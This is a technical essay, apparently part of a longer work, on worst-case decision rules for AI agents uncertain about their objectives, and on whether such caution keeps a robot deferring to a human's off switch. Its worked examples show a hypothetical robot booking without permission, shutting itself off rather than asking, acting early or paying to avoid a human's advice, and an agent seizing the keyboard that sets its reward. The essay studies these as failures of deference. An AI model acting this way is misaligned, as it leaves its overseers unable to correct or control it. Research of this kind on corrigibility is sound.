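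A harder test had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 sensor readings, and the designer's reward function was a weighted sum of them, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava because, with so many readings, some sets of weights gave the same rewards as the designer's on familiar terrain but penalised the readings that lava produced. The method did worse when the designer first ran the readings through a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains. The written reward was then no longer a weighted sum of the readings, so the robot had to both find a sum that approximated it and judge how far to trust the result.

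The robot doesn't need a feature named "lava", but its candidate objectives must be able to give lava different values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of each square. For example, suppose dirt is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), grass is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and a yellow target is (1, 1, 0), and the designer values them at 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Only one set of three weights gives those values, and it values a red lava square at (1, 0.2, 0) at 0.87, almost as much as the target. Every candidate that matches her values for familiar terrain gives lava this same value, so planning for the worst candidate changes nothing.

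### Where the decision rules disagree

If $V(\pi, r)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates, the cautious robot solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; V(\pi, r)$$

This is the maxmin rule applied to objectives. Minimax regret uses the same set differently. It measures each policy against the best that the robot could have done under the same candidate, and minimises the largest shortfall:

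$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r)\right]$$

Suppose Rob is planning a weekend for Alice and has three equally likely candidates for what she wants.

| Action | She would love a trip | She would like a trip | She would rather stay home | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hotel | 100 | 40 | −50 | 30 | −50 | 50 |
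| Guesthouse | 60 | 30 | −10 | 26.7 | −10 | 40 |
| Book nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A robot that maximises expected value books the expensive hotel. One that uses maxmin books nothing, and one that uses minimax regret books the guesthouse, provided it has to pick a single action.

Adding a constant to one candidate's values can change the maxmin choice, though it ought not to matter. Suppose the designer adds 60 to all three values in the "stay home" column. That candidate still ranks the actions in the same order with the same gaps between them, but the worst cases are now 10 for the hotel, 30 for the guesthouse and 0 for booking nothing, so Rob books the guesthouse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with their planner. If an action is worth zero under every candidate, maxmin picks it over any alternative that isn't better under all of them, and the zero point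 of a reward function is usually arbitrary. They tried measuring plans against several reference points, including the robot's starting state. Comparing each plan with the average features of good routes on the original maps worked best, probably because the new maps were similar.

Regret avoids this problem because adding a constant to a column leaves every shortfall unchanged. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used it for multi-step tasks where a person has given only upper and lower bounds on the rewards. If the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any reward function within the bounds.

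Planning to minimize worst-case regret takes more computation than maxmin planning. A maxmin planner can work through a task one step at a time, but a regret planner that did this would let the imagined adversary pick a different reward function at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead start with a few reward functions, find the best policy against them, search for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, add it to the list and repeat. The exact search was feasible only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

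Their robot also uses regret to choose its questions. It asks whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its current bounds, favoring uncertain rewards that its own plan, or the plan that beats it, would collect often. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, although about 68% of the original uncertainty remained. In a problem about sharing computing resources, it asked about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. A maxmin planner that chose questions the same way asked about 68% and ended up with worse policies. In the random problems, the regret planner even beat the maxmin planner on worst-case value after the first few questions, because its questions were more useful.

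Minimising the largest regret can also help during training. An agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the two goals differ in one training level in a hundred, where pursuing the wrong one scores 0 instead of 1. The agent loses only 0.01 on average, which is easy to miss when training is imperfect, but its largest regret is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising expected value can produce this failure, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret can't. In grid-world tests, ordinary training on random levels produced the failure. Methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy. The approach needs training levels where the goals differ and a score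 that reflects the intended goal in those levels.

### Averaging over the bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a middle way between the average and the worst case. Their measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst few per cent of the probability. The robot maximises a blend:

$$\kappa\, E[V(\pi, r)] + (1-\kappa)\, \text{CVaR}[V(\pi, r)]$$

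The user sets $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. In Rob's case, let the tail be the worst third, which is a single candidate for each action. Rob books nothing if $\kappa$ is below 0.27, the guesthouse if it is between 0.27 and 0.92, and the expensive hotel if it is above 0.92.

One of the tests concerns a factory that can replace machine parts at a roughly known cost or leave them alone. Leaving them is cheaper on average, but the chance of a very large cost grows as a machine ages. With $\kappa = 1$, the planner never replaced any parts. With $\kappa = 0$, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones. Settings in between reduced the average value slightly and improved the worst outcomes substantially.

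The robot can also compare each plan with what a human demonstrator would have achieved under the same candidate. In a grid of white and red squares, a demonstrator had crossed only white ones, so the penalty for red was uncertain. A robot that judged plans by their absolute value in the worst 5% of cases took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares also carried a penalty under some candidates. When it judged plans by their shortfall from the demonstrator, it avoided the red squares. This method and *Inverse Reward Design* both depend on sampled candidates. Brown and colleagues limited this method to problems where the effects of actions are known exactly, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous movements and unknown dynamics.

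Tail averages make the robot cautious only about candidates it already has. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, proved a version of this for agents with unknown costs. Under mild conditions, an agent that uses a tail average, or a penalty like the multiplier rule's, has the same optimal policy as an ordinary Bayesian agent with a more pessimistic prior. The new prior still excludes any missing candidate. Brown and colleagues likewise note that their method doesn't guarantee safety, since it protects only against uncertainty that the robot has learned to represent.

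### Caution built into a penalty

Some worst-case planning happens without a list of candidate objectives. Many training methods regularise a policy, meaning that they penalise it for differing from a reference policy. Chatbot developers, for example, often penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a penalty has the same effect as planning against an imagined adversary who can change the reward function within limits. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) contains a similar result for other penalties.

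Suppose a chatbot can give two answers, with scores of 2 and 0, and the original model gives each half the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. The corresponding adversary lowers that answer's score from 2 to 1.43 and raises the other's from 0 to 1.43. The chatbot then has no reason to change how often it gives either answer.

With this penalty, the adversary can subtract $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action $a$ as long as

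$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)} \le 1$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. Any cut therefore has to come with a rise elsewhere. If the original model gives an answer once in a million times, the adversary can cut its score by 10 and raise all the others by only 0.02. If the model gives it half the time, a cut of just 0.5 requires raising the rest by about 1.05. The penalty thus protects well against overrating things the original model hardly ever does, and poorly against overrating its habits.

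This set has an advantage over a list of candidates because it includes reward functions that nobody thought of. But its shape depends on the penalty and the reference policy, not on what people want. The policy's true value is guaranteed to be at least its penalised score only if the true reward function is in the set.

A designer can also start from the set and derive the penalty, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) does. If the adversary can move the vector of rewards in each state by a straight-line distance of up to $\alpha$, the worst case equals the ordinary value minus $\alpha$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a robot that always does the same thing and about 0.71 for one that splits its choices evenly between two actions. With rewards of 2 and 1.9 and $\alpha = 1$, always choosing the better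 action is worth 1 in the worst case, and an even split is worth 1.24. Planning then takes about as long as ordinary planning with a penalty, which avoids much of the extra computation that robustness usually requires. The resulting robot is cautious in that it spreads its choices across actions, which is reasonable when it makes many small choices but odd when it makes one large one.

### Domination by an extreme candidate

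The usual complaint about worst-case planning is that the most alarming candidate objective determines every choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

The alternatives also have weaknesses, which appear if Rob gets a fourth candidate with a probability of one in a million. The tail average below covers the worst half of the probability. The baseline column shows the maxmin choice when Rob measures every action against the guesthouse, which Alice booked last time.

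| Candidate added | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Tail average | Maxmin against a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Guesthouse | Guesthouse | Guesthouse |
| Any trip is worth −1,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Guesthouse | Guesthouse |
| The hotel is worth 1,000, the guesthouse 60 | Nothing | Hotel | Guesthouse | Guesthouse |
| Every action is worth −1,000 | No preference | Guesthouse | Guesthouse | Guesthouse |

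Minimizing the largest regret handles the last case well, because every action has zero regret when all are equally bad. But an extreme candidate can still push Rob toward an action or away from it. If someone adds a remote possibility that Alice would be overjoyed by the hotel, Rob books it, despite the real chance that she would hate it. Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose Rob has the original three candidates but can also book a cruise worth 120, 0 and −200. He wouldn't book the cruise, but its presence raises the guesthouse's largest regret to 60 and leaves the hotel's at 50, so he switches to the hotel.

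The tail average is stable because it gives the new candidate almost no weight. A one-in-a-million loss of 1,000 lowers the value of the guesthouse by only about 0.002. That is sensible if the probability is right, but a robot with a misspecified model may have mistakenly assigned that probability to a real danger. The tail average then barely counts the danger.

A baseline keeps the robot useful without relying on probabilities. Copying the guesthouse booking has a shortfall of zero under every candidate, so Rob does something else only if it is at least as good under all of them. This uses the reference-point effect deliberately. The drawback is that Rob rarely improves on past practice and repeats whatever was wrong with it. If Alice disliked the guesthouse for a reason that none of the candidates can represent, Rob still books it. Giving some weight to the average across candidates, as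 Brown and colleagues do, allows more improvement but makes Rob's choice depend on the probabilities again.

### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and things more complicated than it is. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written in 2020 by Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor, presents a theory of learning for agents in this position. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the truth only has to belong to one of these sets. A hypothesis can therefore describe one regularity and leave the rest open. For example, "every other bit is 0" covers countless sequences, however complicated the remaining bits are.

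*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb's newer introduction to the theory, describes an ordinary Bayesian observer who assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The coin actually lands one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the observer gives a probability of about two thirds to the same outcome again, just before the coin switches to the other, and more data never fixes this error.

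In Gelb's other example, Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who thinks the choice of question has nothing to do with his answers, expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. For any bet she could make, her set of hypotheses includes a way of choosing that costs her money, so she refuses.

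An infra-Bayesian agent applies the maxmin rule to its set, as though an opponent called Murphy chose the world from it. If the set contains the truth, the agent gets at least its policy's worst-case value on average, and usually more, because no opponent is actually choosing the world. When the agent has several such sets as hypotheses and the collection is learnable, it eventually does about as well as if it had known from the start which set contained the truth and planned for the worst case within it.

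An agent that plans for the worst case has to learn from evidence more carefully than a Bayesian does. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then names a side. In one possible world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it names, but after heads it earns 1 for naming tails and 0 for naming heads. Before the toss, the best plan is always to name tails, which guarantees at least 0.5 on average. If the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only what can still happen, either answer could earn 0, so it has no reason to stick to its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember what each world would have paid after tails. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore include this information as well as probabilities.

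The theory takes a bounded utility function as given, so it protects an agent from a wrong picture of the world but not from a wrong objective, which a robot would pursue just as robustly. If the human's preferences were also described with a set, Murphy would choose the worst preferences in it. Suppose Rob knows that a booking saves Alice 10 in fees, but knows only that the rest of its value to her lies between −40 and 40. The worst case is −30, so Rob doesn't book. A partial description of the world can be enough for a useful guarantee because the agent knows what it wants, but partial knowledge of the human's preferences is useful only if it covers most of what is at stake.

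### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that deliberately plans for the worst case among its plausible world-models. Each model predicts both observations and rewards. At every step, the agent takes models from its large collection, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share $b$ of the total probability. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A higher $b$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

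Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor, possibly a person, who can take a step in its place. To decide whether to hand over a step, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It hands over if the mentor's behaviour would be worth more in that world than its own pessimistic plan, by a randomly drawn margin. It always hands over when its own plan has a worst-case value of zero.

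Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that for any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause $E$, even if nobody has described it to the agent.

The proof relies on a model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model more than against the truth, because the two make the same predictions as long as $E$ hasn't happened. If $b$ is high enough to keep the model in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at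 least

$$1 - \frac{1-b}{c_E\, w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true world-model and $c_E$ is the prior probability of the doomsday version relative to it. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $b$ to be 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first could raise $w$ close to 1, and 0.99999 would then be enough.

Leaving out improbable models keeps the agent from being paralysed, and Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which unlimited pessimism did more harm than good. But the models that make the agent safe are also improbable, and a set large enough to include them also includes models in which harmless or welcome events lead to disaster. For example, the agent won't be the first to cure a disease if its set contains a model in which cures end all reward. It can still outdo its mentor at familiar things. When a mentor chooses heads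 or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect it to outperform human mentors on many real tasks, but their argument for this is informal. Their theorems also put no limit on how long the agent will need its mentor.

Both results assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by allowing every world-model that a computer could simulate, but then no real computer can run the agent. Infra-Bayesianism instead assumes that the agent is too small to contain the true model.

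The pessimistic agent also observes its reward at every step, which an assistant can't do. But that reward is ambiguous. It could depend on how satisfied the operators are or on the number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a pessimist would not, because under the satisfaction model doing so would bring very little reward. They don't regard this as settled, and the pessimist is deterred only if the satisfaction model is among its candidates and probable enough to stay in the set.

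## Whether worst-case caution preserves deference

A pessimistic robot has more reason to ask for help, because its own plans look worse to it. But asking has a worst case too, since the human may give the wrong answer. Whether caution preserves deference depends on how much the robot doubts its own estimate and how much it doubts the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper on the off-switch game by suggesting a search for robot policies that are robust to a class of human policies. The results for Rob below are calculations of that kind, applying the cautious decision rules to Neth's hotel bookings. They are new and don't come from the papers that proposed the rules.

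### A human who never errs

If Alice never errs, asking her is at least as good as booking outright or switching off, whatever the booking's value $U$. A decision rule respects dominance if it never ranks one option below another when the first does at least as well in every case. The maxmin rule, the multiplier rule, minimax regret and tail averages all respect dominance, so Rob has no reason to bypass an infallible Alice under any of them.

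In the first hotel example, where the value lies anywhere from −40 to 60, the multiplier rule with $\lambda = 20$ gives

$$-20 \ln\left(0.4 + \frac{1}{100}\int_0^{60} e^{-u/20}\,du\right) \approx -20 \ln 0.590 \approx 10.6$$

for asking. Switching off is worth 0 and booking is worth −7.7. Without distrust, asking was worth 18 and booking 10, so Rob's incentive to ask has grown from 8 to 10.6. It shrinks again under heavy distrust, to 4.0 at $\lambda = 5$, but it stays positive at every $\lambda$ above zero. Asking never yields less than 0 and sometimes yields more, and no reweighting of the outcomes can change that. The off-switch theorem therefore holds for the multiplier rule under its original condition, that Rob gives some probability to both good and bad values.

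The maxmin rule gives a slightly weaker result. Rob did nothing when it was unsure which of three beliefs about Alice was right, because booking was worth −10 on average under the worst of them. Asking is worth 18, 40.5 and 8 under the three beliefs, so a Rob that can ask will ask. But if the uncertainty set contained a belief under which the booking was certainly bad, asking and switching off would both be worth 0 at worst, so they would tie under the rule. Asking would still be the better choice under minimax regret, because it has no regret at any value of $U$.

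### Doubt about the human and doubt about the action

Caution becomes more dangerous once Alice can err. The confident Rob, with its range of −10 to 90, values booking at 40 and asking at $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Alice's error rate. If Rob is sure that she errs 1% of the time, it asks. But if it knows only that her error rate is between 0 and 5%, it assumes 5% under the maxmin rule, which makes asking worth 38.45, so it books without asking.

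Greater caution has made the robot less deferential. Its imagined adversary controls Alice's answers but not the value of the hotel, so all the added pessimism counts against asking her. Nearly all of the 2.05 that asking loses comes from good bookings she might wrongly refuse.

The result changes if the adversary can also lower the booking's value. Suppose the whole range may lie up to 60 lower, so that at worst it runs from −70 to 30. Booking is then worth −20. There is a 30% chance that the booking is good, with an average value of 15, and a 70% chance that it is bad, with an average value of −35. By the formula of Wängberg and colleagues, asking is worth

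$$0.3 \times 0.95 \times 15 \;-\; 0.7 \times 0.05 \times 35 = 3.05$$

This is better than booking or switching off, so Rob asks.

The earlier rule for the tolerable error rate extends to any allowed drop in value. Let $G$ and $L$ be the action's expected gain and expected loss under the least favourable belief. Acting is worth $G - L$ and asking is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$, so Rob asks as long as

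$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(G, L)}{G + L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the highest error rate that Rob allows for.

| Allowed drop in value | Booking at worst | Highest error rate at which Rob asks | What Rob does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.2% | Books |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5% | Books |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | Either |
| 60 | −20 | 15.5% | Switches itself off |
| 80 | −40 | 1.2% | Switches itself off |

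Rob tolerates the most human error when the action's worst average value is zero. Alice's mistakes give Rob a reason to act alone if it has less doubt about the action than this, and a reason not to ask her if it has more, because the action is probably bad and she might approve it by mistake. The tolerable rate also depends on how Rob measures error. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, a rational woman forced to choose between incomparable options appeared to be wrong 24% of the time. With an allowed drop of 60, Rob would switch itself off instead of asking her.

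The multiplier rule does better here when the adversary distorts a single model of both the booking's value and Alice's answer. Confident Rob then asks Alice if her error rate is at most 4.1% at $\lambda = 20$, 8.2% at $\lambda = 10$ and 20.5% at $\lambda = 5$, compared with 1.2% without distrust. The rule magnifies losses, whereas a wrongful refusal only deprives Alice of a gain. With still more distrust, switching off becomes the main alternative to asking again. At $\lambda = 2$, booking has negative value, and Rob switches itself off if Alice's error rate is above about 24%.

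The kind of error matters as much as the rate. The calculations so far assume that Alice is equally likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel and a mediocre one, but a noisily rational human errs mostly when little is at stake. With a reliability of $\beta = 0.15$, she would misjudge a booking worth 5 about 32% of the time, but a booking worth 50 only about once in 1,800 times. Her error rate across Rob's confident range would be 7.9%, and asking her would be about as good as booking. So if Rob considers only noisily rational humans more reliable than this, it still asks, even when it has no doubt about the booking's range. This requires the designer to be right that errors cluster in low-stakes choices. If the set also includes people who are as likely to err about important choices as about minor ones, the limit on the error rate returns to 1.2%.

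### Switching off without asking

A single candidate hypothesis with a bad enough outcome can stop a maxmin robot from asking. For example, suppose confident Rob knows that Alice errs 2% of the time, but also considers it possible that the room has a hidden fault that would make it worth −45 for certain.

| Rob's choice | No fault | Fault | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 40 | −45 | −45 | 45 |
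| Ask | 39.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If there is a fault, Rob gains nothing by asking, and Alice might approve the room by mistake. Under the maxmin rule, Rob therefore switches himself off to avoid an expected loss of 0.9, although asking would probably have been worth almost 40. He does this whenever Alice's error rate is above zero. For a maxmin robot to keep asking a fallible human, every belief in its set must give the action some chance of being good.

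Under minimax regret, the robot asks, because asking comes close to the best option in both cases. With an allowed drop of 60 in the booking's value, it would keep asking until Alice's allowed error rate passed about 61%, which is worse than a coin toss. This is because the set would still include the possibility that she is always right, in which case a robot that ignored her would miss out on a lot of value.

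Switching off unnecessarily wastes the robot's abilities, but it does little other harm if stopping is safe. Sometimes it isn't. Suppose a self-driving car is on a motorway, where carrying on is worth 10 and stopping dead is worth −50. If the passenger wrongly stops the car 5% of the time, leaving the decision to her is worth

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 50 = 7$$

so the car does better to carry on without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in a similar case. A car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone, they write, shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

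Caution about the journey can make this car stop without asking. If the car also allows for a fault that would make carrying on worth −100, the worst case is −100 for carrying on, −52.5 for asking and −50 for stopping. The maxmin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, so the car stops on the motorway. Under minimax regret, the car asks, because asking is at most 3 worse than the best option, while carrying on can be 50 worse and stopping 60 worse.

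Rob's case changes in the opposite direction if stopping might harm Alice. With a drop of 60 in the booking's value, Rob asked up to an error rate of 15.5% and otherwise switched itself off. Suppose Rob also considers it possible that without this booking Alice will have nowhere to sleep, which would be worth −50. It now asks only up to an error rate of about 5.9%, and above that its doubt about Alice makes it book without her permission instead of switching itself off. A cautious robot is therefore easier to keep under control if its designers make sure it can stop safely at any moment.

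### Why a cautious robot may refuse to listen

All these calculations assume that Rob must obey the answer. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to avoid advice it is free to ignore (Good's theorem), but this result does not hold for the maxmin rule.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why with an example. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the draw, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. If the agent learns that the marble comes from urn X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might contain only white marbles or only black ones. The bet is then worth −1 at worst, so a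 maxmin agent refuses it. It would also refuse if it learned that the urn was Y. Learning which urn was selected therefore leaves it with 0 instead of a bet worth 1, so it would pay up to 1 not to know. Joseph Kadane and colleagues had described a similar case in 2008.

Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White thinks they are all in Y. If either were deciding alone, they would want to know which urn it is, bet only on the right one and expect 1.5. But the committee chooses the option with the best worst case, so it will refuse the bet whichever urn comes up. Both members can foresee this and prefer that the committee not find out which urn it is.

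A human's comment can have the same effect as the name of the urn. Suppose Rob is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, and Alice is about to say "yes" or "no". Rob has no idea how accurate she is, or even whether she is right more often than not. If she says nothing, Rob acts and expects a value of 1. If she says either word, Rob declines. Because Rob foresees that any comment would make it too cautious to act, it has a reason to act before she can speak or to pay for her silence.

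This case is extreme because Rob knows nothing about Alice's accuracy, but a milder version gives a similar result. Suppose Rob knows that she is right at least 60% of the time. If Alice says "yes", the action is worth at least 1.4. If she says "no", Rob declines, because she might be right every time. Before she speaks, Rob values listening at half of 1.4, or 0.7, which is less than the 1 it expects from acting at once. Rob would choose to listen only if it knew that she was right at least 75% of the time.

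Neth argues that if a robot is averse to ambiguity, we can no longer argue for its deference on the grounds that it will want to learn about people's preferences. The same is true if the robot follows some decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes, because it then gives more weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Neth responds to the objection that nobody should build such robots by noting that many people dislike risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to do the same.

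Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an expected-utility maximiser, which follows no cautious rule, can also be rationally required to refuse free evidence if it isn't certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. In the off-switch paper, Neth argues that a realistic AI system shouldn't be certain of this. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. A robot can therefore want to avoid a comment it might misinterpret without being pessimistic about anything else.

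### Can a cautious robot be made to listen?

Economists disagree about whether an agent that avoids information is irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such behaviour counts against the whole theory of ambiguity aversion. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft of that paper, illustrates the problem with Ellsberg's urn, where a maxmin agent prefers winning on black or yellow to winning on red or yellow. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to red, because the urn may contain no black balls. It can foresee the switch, so it would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow. An agent that didn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee to postpone its choice, then switch and end up with a bet it could have had for free.

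Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that such an agent values both information and commitment. If it could bind itself to a plan in advance, information could never hurt it, because it could plan to do the same thing whatever it learned. It avoids information only when learning would also leave the decision to a later self with different preferences.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this reply. They accept that a smoker may flush away cigarettes to guard against a later craving, but they argue that a craving is a physical fact, while an agent creates its own model of uncertainty. An agent whose model leads it to prefer ignorance should therefore change the model. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had time to reconsider its preferences, and that calling some urges legitimate and others not is a matter of taste. The dispute matters less for robots,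 which may not be able to revise their own decision rules. A designer who foresees the conflict can choose a different rule or give the robot the power to commit itself.

Commitment makes Rob willing to hear Alice's comment, but not to act on it. If she is right at least 60% of the time, the plan "act only if she says yes" is worth 0.7 at worst, and the plan "act whatever she says" is worth 1, so a committed Rob chooses the second plan. Commitment may not always make an agent willing to listen, either. Li (2015) allows preferences to depend on how information arrives, and shows that an agent that always keeps to its plans can still be averse to receiving partial information. This happens exactly when its preferences have a property called event complementarity, which is closely related to ambiguity aversion.

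Siniscalchi's title refers to three properties, of which a theory of ambiguity can have any two in full but not all three. The properties are allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making choices depend only on what can still happen, and ensuring that the agent carries out its original plan. The remaining proposals for getting an agent to listen each give up a different one.

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restricted attitudes to ambiguity by requiring a "rectangular" uncertainty set. If the agent takes any two distributions in such a set and combines the chances of each message from one with what the other implies after each message, the result must also be in the set. For Rob, this means that Alice's accuracy can be 60% when she says "yes" and 100% when she says "no". The action then has only a 30% chance of being good in the worst case, so acting at once is worth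 0.2. Listening is still worth 0.7, so Rob now wants to hear her. With a rectangular set, the proof of Good's theorem also works for the maxmin rule, because the worst case before a message is built from the worst cases after it.

The rectangular set makes Rob more pessimistic because it discards the knowledge that the action was equally likely to be good or bad. If Rob has no idea how accurate Alice is, it now refuses to act whether or not she speaks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that a set can be rectangular for one kind of news and not for another. In the Ellsberg urn, the set is rectangular if the agent learns whether the ball is red, but not if the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. A designer would have to anticipate every kind of comment people might make, but people often object to things the designer never considered.

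Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that when the agent updates on new evidence, it should discard whichever beliefs would make it abandon its original plan. In the Ellsberg urn, an agent that had planned to bet on black or yellow would stop considering the possibility that fewer than 15 balls are black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent bases its beliefs on its plans.

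For a deferential robot, adjusting beliefs to protect a plan would be a serious mistake. Suppose Rob has no idea how accurate Alice is and plans to act whatever she says. The action is worth taking if its chance of being good is at least 25%. When she says "no", Rob can keep to its plan only by discarding every belief on which she is right more than 75% of the time, so her objection would lead Rob to rule out that she is reliable.

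Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. They prove that this rule sometimes permits an agent to avoid free evidence but never requires it to, so a designer can add an instruction to ask whenever the rule permits asking. If Alice's error rate is between 0 and 5%, confident Rob values asking at between 38.45 and 40.5 and booking at 40. Neither option is better across the whole range, so Rob asks. Under the maxmin rule, it would have booked. If Rob were sure that Alice erred at least 2% of the time, booking would be better under every distribution, so the rule would exclude asking and the instruction wouldn't apply.

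### When the uncertainty set still omits the truth

A cautious robot can defer for the right reason even when its uncertainty set excludes the truth. Suppose confident Rob allows for a drop of up to 10 in the booking's value and an error rate of up to 5%. At worst, booking is worth 30 and asking is worth 30.3, so Rob asks. The room is actually noisy and worth −45 to Alice, far below anything in Rob's set. If she is right 95% of the time, asking cuts the average loss from 45 to 2.25. Rob's guarantee of 30.3 was badly wrong, but it doubted the booking enough to leave the decision to Alice, who knew about the noise. Rob didn't need to know about the noise itself, or how bad the room could be.

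Worst-case caution preserves deference only if the uncertainty set includes enough harm to make asking worthwhile. If an action's value is between 5 and 20 under every candidate, and the human wrongly vetoes 1% of good actions, asking is worth 1% less than acting under every candidate. The dominance argument, which favored deferring to an infallible human, now favors acting without asking. No rule that respects dominance will make the robot ask, however pessimistic the rule is within the set. Carey's robot with the sign error is in this position, and allowing for more human error gives it even more reason not to ask.

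The robot may also be wrong about what the human can notice. If Alice can't tell from the description that the room is noisy, and approves it 60% of the time, asking leads to an average loss of 27. Rob has deferred to her, but it allowed for an error rate of only 5%. Caution about the booking can't make up for this, because once Rob asks, the outcome depends on Alice.

Worst-case rules have one advantage over assigning a probability to a catch-all candidate, since a single approval from Alice could reduce that probability almost to zero. A robot that updates each belief in its uncertainty set separately doesn't drop a belief for becoming improbable. If the set includes a hidden fault, a Rob that minimises its largest regret will still ask after a thousand approvals, so it will never become more independent. If the designer lets Rob drop improbable candidates to make it more useful, a long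 run of quiet rooms can remove the doubt that would have made it ask about a noisy room.

A designer could instead treat the two kinds of human error differently. Suppose Rob assumes that Alice may approve a bad booking but never refuses a good one. If $\varepsilon_-$ is the chance that she approves a bad booking, asking is worth $G - \varepsilon_- L$ and booking is worth $G - L$. Asking is then at least as good as booking under any belief. The two are equal if the belief contains no harmful values, so the designer must tell Rob to ask when they tie. Rob can then be as pessimistic as the designer likes about the room and about Alice's approvals without having a reason to bypass her. Rob might still switch itself off too often, and it would obey a toddler who stopped the car. Neth's objection to giving a robot false beliefs about people also applies here, so the designer would have to keep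 the assumption out of the robot's general model of people and apply it only when the robot decides whether to obey a veto.

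## Shutdown rules that do not rely on learned preferences

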